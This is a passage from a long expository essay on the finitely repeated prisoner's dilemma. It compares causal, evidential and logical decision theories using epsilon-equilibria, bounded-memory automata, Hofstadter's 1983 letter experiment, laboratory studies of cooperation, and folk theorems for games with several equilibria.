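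Whether a small doubt produces cooperation depends on what the players suspect, so anyone who uses the 1982 result to predict cooperation has to justify assuming that they suspect tit for tat. There is a reasonable defence. Kreps and colleagues call the strategy simple and natural, and note that it had won Axelrod's tournament. It is easier to believe that a stranger might return favours than that they might have settled on exploiting you every third round. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that one can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how plausible the irrationality behind it is. Judging that plausibility takes evidence about the players, human or otherwise, which game theory doesn't supply.

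### Ignoring small gains

Nash gave two other explanations for cooperation over 100 rounds in his comments on Flood's draft. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that people play an approximation to an equilibrium, and he pointed out that they cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Both suggestions later became formal models.

The economist Roy Radner developed the idea of approximation in a study of cartels, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980, online edition 2009). The firms in his model know how long their industry will last, but each accepts a strategy that is nearly as good as its best reply. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time.

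Suppose both players use grim trigger in the 100-round dilemma. A player can gain only by defecting in the last round, which yields 201 points instead of 200, an average gain of 0.01 points a round. In a game of N rounds, players who ignore average gains of up to ε a round can therefore cooperate throughout if N is at least 1/ε, even though they know which round is the last and have no doubts about each other.

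Whether the players cooperate can depend on when they measure the gain from defecting. Seen from round 1, a single point out of 200 looks trivial. In round 100, the choice is between 2 points and 3, and in Yudkowsky's story the difference is a million lives. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, work through a version in which players discount later payoffs. If a point in each round is worth 0.95 of a point in the round before, the gain from defecting in round 100 is worth only about 0.006 points in round 1. A player who ignores gains below 0.01 might plan to forgo it. But if the players judge each gain when they could take it, and would take any gain of 1 point, they always defect.

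Radner also considered an intermediate measure, the average gain over the rounds still to come. Suppose the players ignore gains of up to 0.05 points a round. They can then agree to cooperate for 81 rounds and defect for the last 19. The best departure from this agreement is to defect one round early, in round 81, which gains 1 point over the remaining 20 rounds, or exactly 0.05 a round. If they tried to cooperate for longer, the average gain from defecting early would be more than they ignore, so cooperation again ends before the last round.

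Mailath and his co-authors also prove that for a game of fixed length, approximate equilibria of either of their kinds reduce to exact ones once ε is small enough, at least when players don't randomize. Radner's approach sustains cooperation as ε shrinks only if the game gets longer. This limitation seems serious if the players are supposed to be ideal reasoners, but less so if they are people who wouldn't bother to replan a hundred moves to gain half a percent.

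The threats needn't be as severe as grim trigger. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, study strategies that punish a first defection for a limited time and then forgive it, but end cooperation for good after a second. The first punishment must last long enough to cancel the defector's gain, and enough rounds must remain afterwards for the injured player to want to resume cooperation. With the standard payoffs and no discounting, one round of mutual defection meets these conditions if at least two rounds follow it.

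### Limited memory

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) limits the complexity of the players' strategies without changing what they know or their willingness to pursue small gains. Players choose simple machines to play for them. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat, for example, needs two states.

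To cooperate for 99 rounds with a steady cooperator and then defect, a machine needs 100 states, because if it returned to an earlier state it would repeat the same states forever and never reach the defection. Suppose each player's machine can have from 2 to 99 states. If both choose grim trigger, which takes two states, they get 200 points each. The latest either could first defect is round 99, which would also yield 200 (98 rounds at 2, then 3, then 1). Neither gains by switching, so cooperation in all 100 rounds is an exact Nash equilibrium.

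Neyman's theorem covers much larger memories than this. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman states that for any whole number k, if the game is long enough and each machine's maximum size lies between the k-th root and the k-th power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of full cooperation. A machine near the upper limit has more than enough states to count the rounds. To prevent this, the players fill its memory with randomly chosen sequences of moves that each machine must remember and follow, so a machine that used those states for counting would make mistakes and trigger punishment.

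Over 100 rounds, a machine with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, can carry out any strategy, and if both players can use machines that large, constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that in long games it is enough to limit one player to a machine whose size is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The range of possible equilibrium payoffs then approaches that of the folk theorems, so limited memory makes cooperation possible but not the only outcome.

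A researcher can limit the strategies without meaning to model memory. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) traces the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to the short list of strategies it allowed. With that list, the game had many cooperative equilibria and none in which everyone simply defected. In new simulations that preserved the equilibria of the full finite game, cooperation eventually died out, though partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. The LessWrong tournament had begun to unravel in the same way.

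### Whose result is fragile?

These models give causal theorists an answer to the charge that their cooperation is fragile. Constant defection over 100 rounds is fragile too, because it depends on standard assumptions that nobody has ever fully met. It can disappear if the players ignore a gain of half a percent or use machines with 99 states, and in a long enough game it disappears if Bob is not quite certain that Ann is selfish.

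A critic can reply that causal reasoners seem to need some uncertainty about the other player before they can cooperate. Ann and Bob both benefit from his suspicion that she might not be a rational egoist. If she could prove that she was one, they would each get about 1 point a round instead of nearly 2 in a very long game. Better reasoners who understood each other better might therefore do worse, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked about two superintelligences. If they reduced the doubt to one in a million, the 1982 proof would guarantee imitation only while more than 8 million rounds remained, and in a game of fixed length, cooperation disappears as the doubt approaches zero. By contrast, certainty helps two copies that follow LDT, because their cooperation depends on knowing that they are copies.

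The causal theorist's answer seems better for predicting what real players will do, since they always have some doubt about each other. It doesn't remove the critic's objection, which concerns what causal reasoners would do if they knew each other perfectly. But that objection doesn't depend on the game having 100 rounds. Perfectly informed causal reasoners defect against each other even in a one-round game, and a selfish player in the reputation model still defects in the last round.

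## What people do in one-shot and repeated games

Since Flood and Dresher's first experiment in 1950, researchers have had many people play the prisoner's dilemma for small sums. The results of one-shot games may show whether people reason as if their own choice determined the other player's. The results of repeated games show how much people care about the ending and whether they reason backwards from it.

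### Hofstadter's letter

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect. That choice would be their move in a one-round dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Scientific American paid $5 for defecting against a cooperator, $3 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone (Hofstadter 1985, *Metamagical Themas*). Each player would get 19 × 3 = $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter told the players not to consult anyone and to try to make as much money as possible for themselves, not to beat the others.

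Hofstadter hoped that all twenty would cooperate and expected most of them to. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got 6 × 5 + 13 × 1 = $43, and each cooperator got 5 × 3 = $15.

Under CDT, all six cooperators made a mistake, since any one of them could have had $39 by switching. Under LDT, whether they did depends on how many of the other players would have switched too. Suppose m of the other nineteen would choose whatever you choose, and the rest cooperate 30 percent of the time, as the whole group did.

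- Cooperate: 3m + 0.9 × (19 − m)
- Defect: m + 2.2 × (19 − m)

Cooperating is better if m is at least 8. Hofstadter thought m should be 19, because superrational players all reason alike. He also checked whether such players could do better by randomizing. If both players in a pair independently cooperate with probability c, each expects 1 + 3c − c² dollars, which is $2.25 if they each flip a fair coin and $3 if they are certain to cooperate.

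Hofstadter's friends explained their choices to him by phone. David Policansky and Dorothy Denning gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he decided that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat theirs as fixed, which is the reasoning behind CDT. Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments had made tit for tat famous, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

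Hofstadter quotes three cooperators' reasons, and none of them used his argument. One had flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. The third didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. His reputation mattered more to him than the payoffs, so he may not have been playing a prisoner's dilemma.

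Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that everyone was thinking the same things he was. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven cooperators, and he was nearly exactly right. But he then treated that number as fixed and calculated that defecting would earn him about three times as much. Hofstadter objects that the others, if they were like Buresh, would do the same calculation. Buresh's reasoning is still consistent. If similar people vary in what they finally do, you can estimate from your own inclinations roughly how many will cooperate, and your final choice may add very little to that estimate. For the same reason, EDT recommends defecting against a copy of yourself when you both randomize with a probability you already know.

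Hofstadter similarly extrapolates from the early replies. The first seven were five to two for defection, which scales up to about fourteen to six among twenty. He compares this to television networks predicting an election from a few towns. This shows how some people's choices can be evidence about other people's without causing them. But cooperating is justified only if the others are considerably more likely to cooperate if you do than if you don't. Among the twenty, 56 percent of pairs made the same choice. That is about what you would expect if each person had an independent 30 percent chance of cooperating, and well below the 71 percent that these payoffs require.

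We can't infer from the figures what the other nineteen players would have done if one had chosen differently. Hofstadter's friends were also a small and unusual sample, and he later wished that the letter had stressed that all the players were rational. Without that statement, the players lacked the shared knowledge that defines a mirrored dilemma. The experiment shows that bright people don't automatically treat each other as copies, but not what they would do if they were sure they were copies.

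### When people know the other player's move

Hofstadter would cooperate even if the others' answers were already on the table in opaque envelopes. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared what people do in that position with what they do when they know the other player's move. Many of their subjects defected when they knew the move, whether it was to cooperate or defect, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

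This violates the sure-thing principle, the principle that if you would make the same choice whichever of two facts you learned, you should make that choice before learning either. A follower of CDT would defect in all three cases.

The pattern makes sense under EDT. While you don't know the other player's move, you cooperate if you think they are likely enough to match your choice. Once you know they have cooperated, your move is no longer evidence about theirs, so you defect, which gets you 3 rather than 2 with the standard payoffs. LDT would usually give the same result. The other player chose without knowing your move, so their reasoning is much more like yours before you learn their move than after.

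I find this the most suggestive evidence that some people reason as if their choice determined the other player's, because the usual explanations of kindness don't fit it. With the standard payoffs, someone who cares about the other player has just as much reason to cooperate after learning that player's move as before. Someone who likes to return favours has more reason to cooperate with a player they know has cooperated than with one whose move they don't know.

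But Shafir and Tversky don't regard the pattern as good reasoning. They think people facing uncertainty often fail to work through each branch of a decision, and they interpret behaviour in Newcomb's problem the same way. They introduced the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if you could influence something you know you can't. Someone who hadn't thought the branches through could make the same three choices as a careful follower of EDT.

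In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) used four games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Each participant played one game, once. The cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent as that payoff increased.

Selfish followers of CDT would have defected in all four games. EDT and LDT explain the results better, because a larger reward reduces how similar the players must be for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the reward rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and the other standard payoffs stay the same, the required probability of a match falls from 86 to 67 percent. But the same change also makes cooperation easier for someone who is simply kind, because they give up only 0.5 instead of 1.5 by not exploiting a cooperator. Charness and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about how many people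 would cooperate closely tracked the actual rates. Many may therefore have cooperated because they expected others to.

In a supplement to *Magical Thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2016) show that, in prisoner's dilemmas, their model of magical thinking is logically distinct from standard models of altruism, reciprocity and dislike of unequal outcomes. It should therefore be possible to find sets of choices that fit one model but not another, though a single cooperation rate, however precise, isn't enough to distinguish them.

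### The same length with and without a known end

Early experiments with uncertain endings had mixed results. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978 that first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent as the continuation probability δ rose from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their next study, in 1983, which had twice as many subjects, first-round cooperation was 18 percent at the lowest δ and 37 percent when δ was 0.5, but only 29 percent at the highest. In both studies the subjects were really playing against the experimenter, who used a fixed strategy, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

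A higher δ also makes the game longer on average. People might cooperate more in long games whether or not there is a known last round, in which case the result would be little evidence for or against the theory.

Dal Bó separated the two effects. In half of his sessions, a public die roll after each round decided whether the game continued, with the probability of continuing, δ, set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games had fixed lengths of 1, 2 and 4 rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. Up to 60 people took part in each session, using computer terminals. Nobody met the same person in more than one game, and Dal Bó arranged the pairs so that a player's actions could not influence, even indirectly, how later opponents played against them.

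People cooperated 9 percent of the time in one-shot games and 38 percent of the time when δ was 3/4. In the last round of fixed games, they cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They also cooperated less in the first round of a fixed game than in the first round of a random game with the same average length (four rounds when δ is 3/4, for example). So they seem to have taken the ending of fixed games into account from the start, as the theory predicts.

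Dal Bó tested the theory more closely by using two sets of payoffs:

| | T | R | P | S | Lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium | Outcomes with mutual cooperation when δ is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set** | 100 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0.54 | Under 3% |
| **Second set** | 100 | 75 | 45 | 10 | 0.45 | Almost 19% |

When δ is 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only with the second set of payoffs. The difference in cooperation is large for a change of 10 points, but part of it might not be due to equilibrium. Mutual cooperation also pays more in the second set, and Charness and colleagues found that this affects cooperation even in a single round.

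Still, 19 percent is not very much. In an equilibrium, each player expects the other to cooperate, but a player in a laboratory has just met a stranger. Suppose the stranger either uses grim trigger or always defects. With the second set of payoffs and δ at 1/2, these are your expected totals:

| | Against grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **You use grim trigger** | 150 | 55 |
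| **You always defect** | 145 | 90 |

Using grim trigger gains you 5 points if the stranger uses it too and loses you 35 if not, so it is worthwhile only if you are at least 87.5 percent confident that the stranger does. When δ is 3/4, the required confidence falls to 35 percent, or to 31 percent with the first set of payoffs. A causal reasoner with sensible doubts would therefore often defect, even though the game has a cooperative equilibrium.

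Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game that isolates this kind of doubt. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Pushing it earns you $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Nobody can gain by exploiting anyone else. Hofstadter would refrain without hesitation, but Wolf said he would push even if he knew the other players were logicians. If you think the others decide independently, refraining pays more on average only if each of them is at least 89 percent likely to refrain.

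In a later experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each person play between 23 and 77 games with the same payoffs and δ. Cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience when it was not an equilibrium, but even when it was, experienced players often failed to achieve it. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore doubt the common assumption that people will make the most of any chance to cooperate.

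### Departures from backward induction

When the number of rounds is fixed, people respond to the approaching end but don't fully follow backward induction. Dal Bó cites four studies of ten-round games, published between 1986 and 2002, that all found high cooperation in the first rounds and a decline towards the last.

In Dal Bó's own fixed-length games, which were shorter, cooperation began above 20 percent and fell as people played more games. Over the same period, people learned to cooperate in some of the games with a random ending. His explanation is that people rarely interact in situations with a last stage that everyone knows about. They bring habits from ordinary life, where what you do today usually affects how others treat you later. If even a few people are slow to adapt, the results can differ greatly from the theory's prediction.

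This fits the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a small chance of facing tit for tat leads selfish players to cooperate. James Andreoni and John Miller tested the idea in 1993 by telling people the probability that their opponent was a robot playing tit for tat. People cooperated more when that probability was higher.

The decline in cooperation with experience is some evidence for backward induction, or at least for learning that produces the same result. But Dal Bó's players had to reason back through four rounds at most, so we can't infer that people would eventually defect in every round of a game they knew would last a hundred rounds.

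### Playing against a robot with a known strategy

If doubt about the other player explains most of the gap between how people play and what theory predicts, the gap should shrink when people know how the other player will play. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play 24 games against a robot that they knew used grim trigger. Before each choice, the screen showed the current δ and the move the robot was about to make. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz about the rules correctly before they could start.

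With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, cooperating is worthwhile only if δ is above 1/2. The researchers used six values of δ, each in four games. A player trying to maximize their expected points should have cooperated throughout the eight games in which δ was 0.67 or 0.7, and defected throughout the other sixteen. One sample had 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and another had 149 online workers in the United States.

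The table gives first-round cooperation rates. The figures for people playing people are estimates that Duffy and colleagues derived from a survey of earlier experiments.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best choice against the robot** | 0% | 100% |
| **Students against the robot** | 10% | 76% |
| **Online workers against the robot** | 26% | 74% |
| **People against people, without experience** | 46% | 56% |
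| **People against people, after 25 games** | 16% | 63% |

People who faced the robot responded much more strongly to δ than inexperienced people playing each other. This suggests that doubt about the other player matters a good deal. Because a human opponent might always defect, the survey's figures also include a stricter condition for cooperation than the equilibrium one. One common test requires grim trigger to do better than always defecting when the opponent is equally likely to play either strategy. With the standard payoffs, this raises the minimum δ from 1/2 to 2/3.

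Yet hardly anyone made the best choice against the robot in all 48 rounds. Two of the 100 students and one of the 149 online workers did, as did 3 percent of a third sample, made up of students who mostly faced higher values of δ. When δ was 0.4, more than half of the people in the first two samples cooperated in the first round, although defecting was the best choice.

Some of the mistakes are very hard to explain. About half of the people in the first two samples cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, which can only lose points against grim trigger.

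Another common mistake was to cooperate at first and then defect, apparently because people guessed that the game was about to end. The researchers call this "end-timing". In the first version of the study, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) calculate that a student who could foresee the last round of every game would have earned 4,680 points, compared with 4,050 for the best strategy without that foresight.

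But nobody could foresee the last round. When δ is 0.7, defecting gains you 45 points now and loses you 45 in every later round. However many rounds you have played, you can expect an average of 2.33 more, so defecting leaves you 60 points worse off on average. Trying to time a defection to the last round became more common with practice. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning also seemed more likely to try it.

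People therefore seem to look for a last round even in a game that doesn't have a predictable one. In other experiments, then, a player who suddenly defects after mutual cooperation may have stopped trusting the other player, or may just be guessing that the game is nearly over.

### Why behaviour can't settle what is rational

The robot always follows a simple rule and neither runs your decision procedure nor tries to predict you. CDT, EDT and LDT therefore all recommend the same moves against it, but at least 97 percent of people failed to make them. So what most people do can't be a reliable guide to what is rational. If the fourteen defectors among Hofstadter's friends were evidence that defection is correct, the people who cooperated with a robot that was bound to defect would be evidence that cooperating with it is correct.

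Where the theories disagree, a person's choice depends on their values and beliefs as well as on how they decide. Someone who cooperates once with a stranger could be following EDT or LDT, or they could be generous, worried about their reputation or confused. Someone who defects could be following LDT and think that the stranger reasons differently. Hofstadter's defectors would all have been right under LDT if each had thought that fewer than eight others would follow their choice. Arbital concedes that people's knowledge of each other's reasoning is "probabilistic at best", so Dal Bó's 9 percent cooperation rate in one-shot games does not count much against LDT.

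Earnings don't settle the matter either. Hofstadter's defectors made nearly three times as much as his cooperators, but comparing players in the same group holds the other players' choices nearly fixed, as CDT does. A whole group of twenty cooperators would have made $57 each. A supporter of LDT will care about this comparison between groups only if the players' choices depend on each other, which we can't tell from the payments.

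Learning from experience has the same limitation. Someone who plays one stranger after another and notices which move has the higher payoff will drift towards defection, because changing their own move doesn't change the strangers' moves. The language model Kimi learned to defect against its own copies for a similar reason. The fall in cooperation among experienced players shows that these games reward defection, but an hour of playing strangers teaches a person nothing about playing an exact copy of themselves, which no laboratory can supply.

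The repeated games reveal more about people than about the dispute between the theories. A higher δ makes people cooperate more, but it would do the same to followers of all three theories. When the number of rounds is fixed, the experimenter can make it nearly common knowledge by announcing it to everyone in the room. Nobody can do the same for the players' rationality, especially given how people played against the robot. So cooperation in the first of ten known rounds is compatible with the claim that causal reasoners would defect in all ten if they had full common knowledge of each other's rationality.

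## Is dependence on the number of rounds a fault or a modelling choice?

Critics of causal reasoning object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't go from full cooperation to none because of an apparently minor fact, such as whether the players know which round is last. King's *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists the repeated dilemma among games in which backward induction leads to a "clearly terrible" first move. King suspects that economists settled on their definition of rationality because they could calculate with it and it worked for most problems they tried. Defenders of game theory answer that a known ending does change the players' incentives, and that the modeller has to decide whether the players are thinking about the ending at all.

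### What jumps

We can state the objection exactly in terms of average payoffs per round. If a game has N rounds and this is common knowledge, both players defect in every round of every equilibrium, so each averages 1, whether N is 10 or 10 million. In the open-ended game, by the folk theorems, any available pair of averages above 1, including 2 each, can occur in equilibrium if the continuation probability δ is close enough to 1. The equilibrium averages of the N-round game therefore stay at 1 as N grows, rather than approaching those of the open-ended game. According to Benoît and Krishna, attempts to resolve this "finite horizon paradox" led to much of the work on folk theorems.

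When players learn which round is the last, they lose every equilibrium of the open-ended game except defecting in every round. Cooperation was possible before then, but not certain.

The payoffs from a given pair of strategies don't jump either. Two players who use grim trigger average 2 points a round in both games, and over N known rounds neither could gain more than 1/N of a point a round by departing from it. But any gain, even a ten-millionth of a point a round, rules out an equilibrium.

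The size of the stakes makes no difference. With the twin dilemma's dollar amounts, two players who always cooperated would earn $100 million each over 100 rounds, but in equilibrium they earn $100,000 each. The reasoning that leads to this equilibrium starts from the extra $1,000 either player could make by defecting in the last round. This indifference to the stakes seems harder to defend than the dependence on N.

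### The game that the players see

In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that a game should describe a situation as the players perceive it, even if that differs from the physical rules. He treats game theory as a study of the concepts people use to reason about conflict, rather than an attempt to predict their behaviour.

Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) applies this view to the number of rounds. An open-ended game is the right model if the players believe after each round that another will follow, and a finite game is right if they clearly perceive a final round. Human relationships all end, but we don't have to model every one as a finite game. Two people who deal with each other often may ignore the ending until it is close, and an open-ended game may describe their thinking better until then.

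The two authors then disagree, in passages marked with their initials. Rubinstein would use an open-ended game even for laboratory subjects who know they will play the dilemma exactly twenty times, because he thinks they will probably ignore the last round until they are close to it. He finds the difference between the fixed-length and open-ended models "attractive", since a known ending can change how people behave. His examples are the last few months of a presidency and the efforts of religions to persuade their believers that there is life after death.

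Rubinstein is clearly right about incentives near the end, and a theory that ignored them would be a worse theory.

Osborne finds the gap unappealing in some cases. He thinks that if people who face a distant known ending behave as if there were none, a model with a known ending should predict this. Switching to an open-ended model doesn't explain their behaviour, because the open-ended game has so many equilibria that almost anything they did would fit one of them. It also doesn't predict how their behaviour varies with the payoffs or the number of rounds.

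Benoît and Krishna find it curious that otherwise rational players would see twenty rounds as endless. They add that people typically start defecting near the end, which the open-ended model gives little reason to expect. Some finite models fit this behaviour better, such as those in which players have a small doubt about each other or ignore small gains.

The open-ended model suits players who ignore the ending until it is close only if they also don't think ahead to when they will stop ignoring it. Suppose Ann and Bob both know that they will start to take round 100 seriously in round 95. They can then expect each other to defect from round 95 onwards, and backward induction runs from there to round 1. Failing to look ahead is believable of people in a laboratory, but not of the two superintelligences Yudkowsky asked about.

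A modeller also has to choose between the two games before seeing the results. Calling a game open-ended because the players cooperated, or finite because they defected, doesn't explain their behaviour. Rubinstein's criterion is whether players explicitly consider the last round when they plan their strategy, which a modeller could check separately from whether they cooperate. For example, the modeller could ask players to explain their plans before round 1, or record whether they look up how many rounds are left.

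Existing experiments offer a cruder check. Dal Bó's players cooperated less from the first round when they knew the game's length, so they seem to have been thinking about the ending. But some people who played against Duffy and colleagues' robot also tried to guess the last round. By Rubinstein's criterion, we might have to model them as playing a finite game, even though the researchers had designed an open-ended one.

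Two players may also see the same game differently. If Ann thinks about round 100 from the start and Bob doesn't, neither model describes them both, and Ann's best plan depends on what she knows about Bob.

Rubinstein can accept most of this, because he doesn't claim to predict anything. But then he can't count people's cooperation over twenty rounds as evidence for his choice of model. He also doesn't answer the critic's question of what players should do if they do take the last round into account.

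### Games with more than one equilibrium

The collapse of cooperation depends on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium. In the last round, players must play an equilibrium of that round. If there is only one, their earlier moves can't affect what they play, but if there are several, they can let their earlier moves decide which one they play.

Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that this is often enough to restore cooperation. Under weak conditions, as the known number of rounds N grows, these games have subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come arbitrarily close to any that the folk theorems allow for the open-ended game.

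Suppose we add a third option, fighting, to the standard dilemma. A player who fights gets −1 whatever the other does, and anyone who doesn't fight back gets −2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, −1 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **You fight** | −1, −2 | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of a single round. Mutual fighting is another, because if only one player stops fighting, that player gets −2 instead of −1. Mutual cooperation still isn't an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by defecting.

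Suppose Ann and Bob now play 100 rounds, and the number of rounds is common knowledge. They plan to cooperate in rounds 1 to 99 and to defect in round 100. If either departs from the plan before round 100, both will fight in every remaining round. By defecting in round 99, Ann would gain 1 point in that round (3 instead of 2) and lose 2 points in round 100 (−1 instead of 1). She would lose more by defecting earlier. Neither has a reason to depart from the plan, so they finish with 99 × 2 + 1 = 199 points each.

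Ann and Bob are both causal reasoners, have no doubts about each other, and reason back from the last round as before. Their threat is credible because fighting is the best reply to fighting. The same plan would work with only two rounds, and they would cooperate in the first.

A weaker threat can also work if the game is long enough. Suppose that a player who fights gets 0.9 whatever the other does, and anyone who doesn't fight back gets 0. Mutual fighting is now only 0.1 worse than mutual defection, so it takes ten rounds of fighting to cancel the gain from one defection. Ann and Bob can cooperate for 90 rounds and defect for the last 10, which earns them 190 points each. If mutual fighting were only 0.02 worse, they could cooperate for the first 50 rounds. Under this kind of plan, the number of cooperative rounds out of 100 falls gradually as the threat weakens.

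Benoit and Krishna's result requires each player to have a better and a worse equilibrium. Smith (1995) found the exact condition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. Roughly, it can be enough that one player has something to lose at the end. The others can use that to influence this player's moves in the rounds just before. Those moves can then reward or punish another player, and so on until everyone has something to lose.

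The threat to fight has a weakness if the players can talk. Once Ann has defected in round 99, she and Bob would both rather forget about it and get 1 each in round 100 than fight and get −1 each. If they foresee this agreement, the threat no longer deters anyone, and cooperation unravels back to round 1. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies equilibria that are immune to such agreements. As games get longer, the average payoffs from these equilibria either settle on a single pair or approach a range of efficient pairs, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Grim trigger has a similar weakness in the open-ended game, since after a defection both players would rather start cooperating again than defect for ever.

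Cooperation isn't always possible in an open-ended game, either. In an example from Benoît and Krishna, mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0 and cooperating alone pays −3. The chance of another round starts close to 1 and falls slowly towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. If defecting against a cooperator pays 5, both players get 0 in every equilibrium, however slowly the chance falls. If it pays 4 and the chance falls slowly enough, the players can sustain any average payoffs that the folk theorems allow.

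The grim-trigger formula helps explain the difference. The minimum δ is 0.6 when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5, and 0.5 when it is 4. The actual δ eventually falls below 0.6 but always stays above 0.5. The two versions have the same time structure, and neither has a last round. Benoît and Krishna conclude that whether a game is finite matters less than whether the players can still make serious threats near its end.

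These results show that game theory does not generally treat long finite games and open-ended ones differently. Osborne and Rubinstein call the repeated prisoner's dilemma an extreme case of the difference, far from a general one. But the results don't restore cooperation in the dilemma itself. A critic could also object that Ann and Bob cooperate in the example only because they have a new way to hurt each other, whereas two copies who follow LDT would cooperate without it.

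### Prediction and advice

We can use an equilibrium to predict what players will do or to advise a player on what to do. Evidence has counted against the prediction that people will defect in all 100 rounds from the earliest experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time as Flood and Dresher and found that neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played as backward induction implies.

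Osborne attributes such failures more to the backward induction built into subgame-perfect equilibrium than to the known ending. That can't be the whole explanation for the prisoner's dilemma because, as he and Rubinstein note, both players also defect in every round in every Nash equilibrium. Players may also guess wrongly about each other's strategies, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.

Suppose Bob hasn't thought about round 100 and asks an adviser how he should play. Once the adviser mentions that round 100 is the last, Bob perceives a final round, so by Rubinstein's criterion the finite game becomes the right model. If the adviser instead tells Bob to treat the game as open-ended, he may cooperate in round 100 and lose a point with no benefit in return.

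Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed treating finite games as one-player decision problems. At each move, you assign a probability to every later choice in the game, then use backward induction to find your best option given those beliefs, without assuming that everyone will play an equilibrium.

Rosenthal wrote about games in which players take turns, but his idea also applies to the repeated dilemma. Suppose you and the other player have both cooperated so far, and you expect them to defect for good after any defection. You are deciding whether to defect now or wait one more round. Let c be the probability that, if you cooperate now, the other player will cooperate in both this round and the next.

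- Waiting costs you 1 point in this round, whatever the other player does.
- With probability c, it also lets you defect against a cooperator in the next round, which gets you 3 instead of 1.

Waiting therefore gains you 2c − 1 on average, and you should cooperate now if c is above 1/2. The number of rounds doesn't appear in this condition, so the ending matters only through its effect on c (and in the last round, where there is nothing to wait for). For instance, if you are sure that the other player will cooperate through round 97 and defect from round 98, you should start defecting in round 97.

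If rationality is common knowledge, c must be zero in every round, which again leads to constant defection. A CDT agent with different beliefs can give a less drastic answer.

However, Rosenthal's proposal doesn't settle what c should be. If the other player is making the same calculation about you, your estimate of their behaviour depends on their estimate of yours.

### What LDT is sensitive to

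Against an exact copy, LDT recommends cooperating in every round, however many rounds there are. But the number of rounds matters to a follower of LDT who isn't sure the other player is a copy.

Suppose the other player is a copy of you with probability q and otherwise always defects. You could cooperate in round 1 and keep cooperating only if the other player also cooperated. Compared with always defecting, this gains you N points against a copy and loses you 1 point against a defector, so it is worthwhile if q is above 1/(N + 1). The condition is almost the same for a causal reasoner who suspects that the other player might be playing tit for tat, except that the probability of tit for tat has to be above 1/N.

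| Number of rounds | CDT: how likely tit for tat must be | LDT: how likely a copy must be |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No probability is enough | 50% |
| **2** | 50% | 33% |
| **10** | 10% | 9.1% |
| **100** | 1% | 0.99% |

Under either theory, you need less confidence in the other player as the game gets longer. The two theories differ a lot over one round and hardly at all over 100, as long as the players have this sort of doubt about each other.

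A small change in belief can also end all cooperation between LDT followers. Suppose two players are exact copies, but each thinks there is only a 0.5 percent chance of this and that the other player will otherwise always defect. Both defect in all 100 rounds and get 100 points each. If each had put the chance at 1.5 percent, both would have cooperated throughout and got 200 points each. This difference in points is as big as the one between exactly 100 known rounds and an average of 100.

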